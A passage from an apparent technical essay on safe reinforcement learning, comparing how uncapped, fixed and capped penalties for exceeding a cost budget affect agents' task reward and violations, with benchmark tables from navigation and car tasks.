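| One agent for many budgets | Excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Separate agent for this budget | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Separate agent for this budget | Excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

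Penalising the excess made violations rarer and smaller. In the first pair, episodes that went over budget did so by an average of 6.4 instead of 21. The task reward hardly changed in the first pair but fell by about a fifth in the second.

The last column resembles the number of false claims per flawed answer calculated earlier for language models. Penalising the excess reduced this figure in all sixteen navigation tasks when one agent learned to handle many budgets, and in twelve of the sixteen when each budget had its own agent. The experiment compares two uncapped penalties, so it shows that the shape of the penalty can affect the size of violations but doesn't measure how much damage a cap does.

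Moghimi and Ávila Pires also argue that Sauté RL's fixed penalty gives an agent little guidance once it is over budget, because it makes all violations equally bad. They prefer penalties that grow with the violation, but point out that the version by Jiang and colleagues makes the reward jump at the moment the agent goes over budget, which a critic finds hard to learn. Their benchmark results for the car task look like strong support:

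| Method | Task reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty on average cost | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| PPO with Sauté RL | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| PPO with episodes that end when the budget runs out | 18.7 | 18.4 |

However, UCP also has a better critic and other improvements. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave these to an agent with an ordinary limit on average cost, it earned 36.7 at a cost of 19.2, so most of UCP's lead in task reward comes from something other than the shape of its penalty. The fairest comparison in the table is between the three PPO methods. Sauté RL earned the least of these, but they differ in more than whether the penalty is flat.

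UCP keeps its training signal bounded by dividing the combined objective by 1 + λ. With λ = 4, the task reward has a weight of 0.2 and the excess cost a weight of 0.8. As λ rises, the penalty can become as large as necessary relative to the task reward without the updates growing in proportion, because the weight on the task reward shrinks. A designer could do the same with a fixed penalty by scaling down the task reward rather than capping the penalty, though this weakens the incentive to do the task well.

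Such a method can make an agent too cautious or too careless. Because the excess is never negative, a target of zero lets λ rise but never fall, so mistakes early in training leave it too high. In that case, with a budget of zero, the car earned only 13.3, compared with 28.4 when the algorithm tolerated an average excess of 0.0001. A budget also leaves the first errors unpenalised, and in tasks with a speed limit, the agents tended to drive too fast at the start, use up their budget, and then slow down. A capped penalty instead applies to early errors and stops growing once it reaches the cap. If even one error does serious harm, the designer has to combine the budget with a penalty that starts at the first error.
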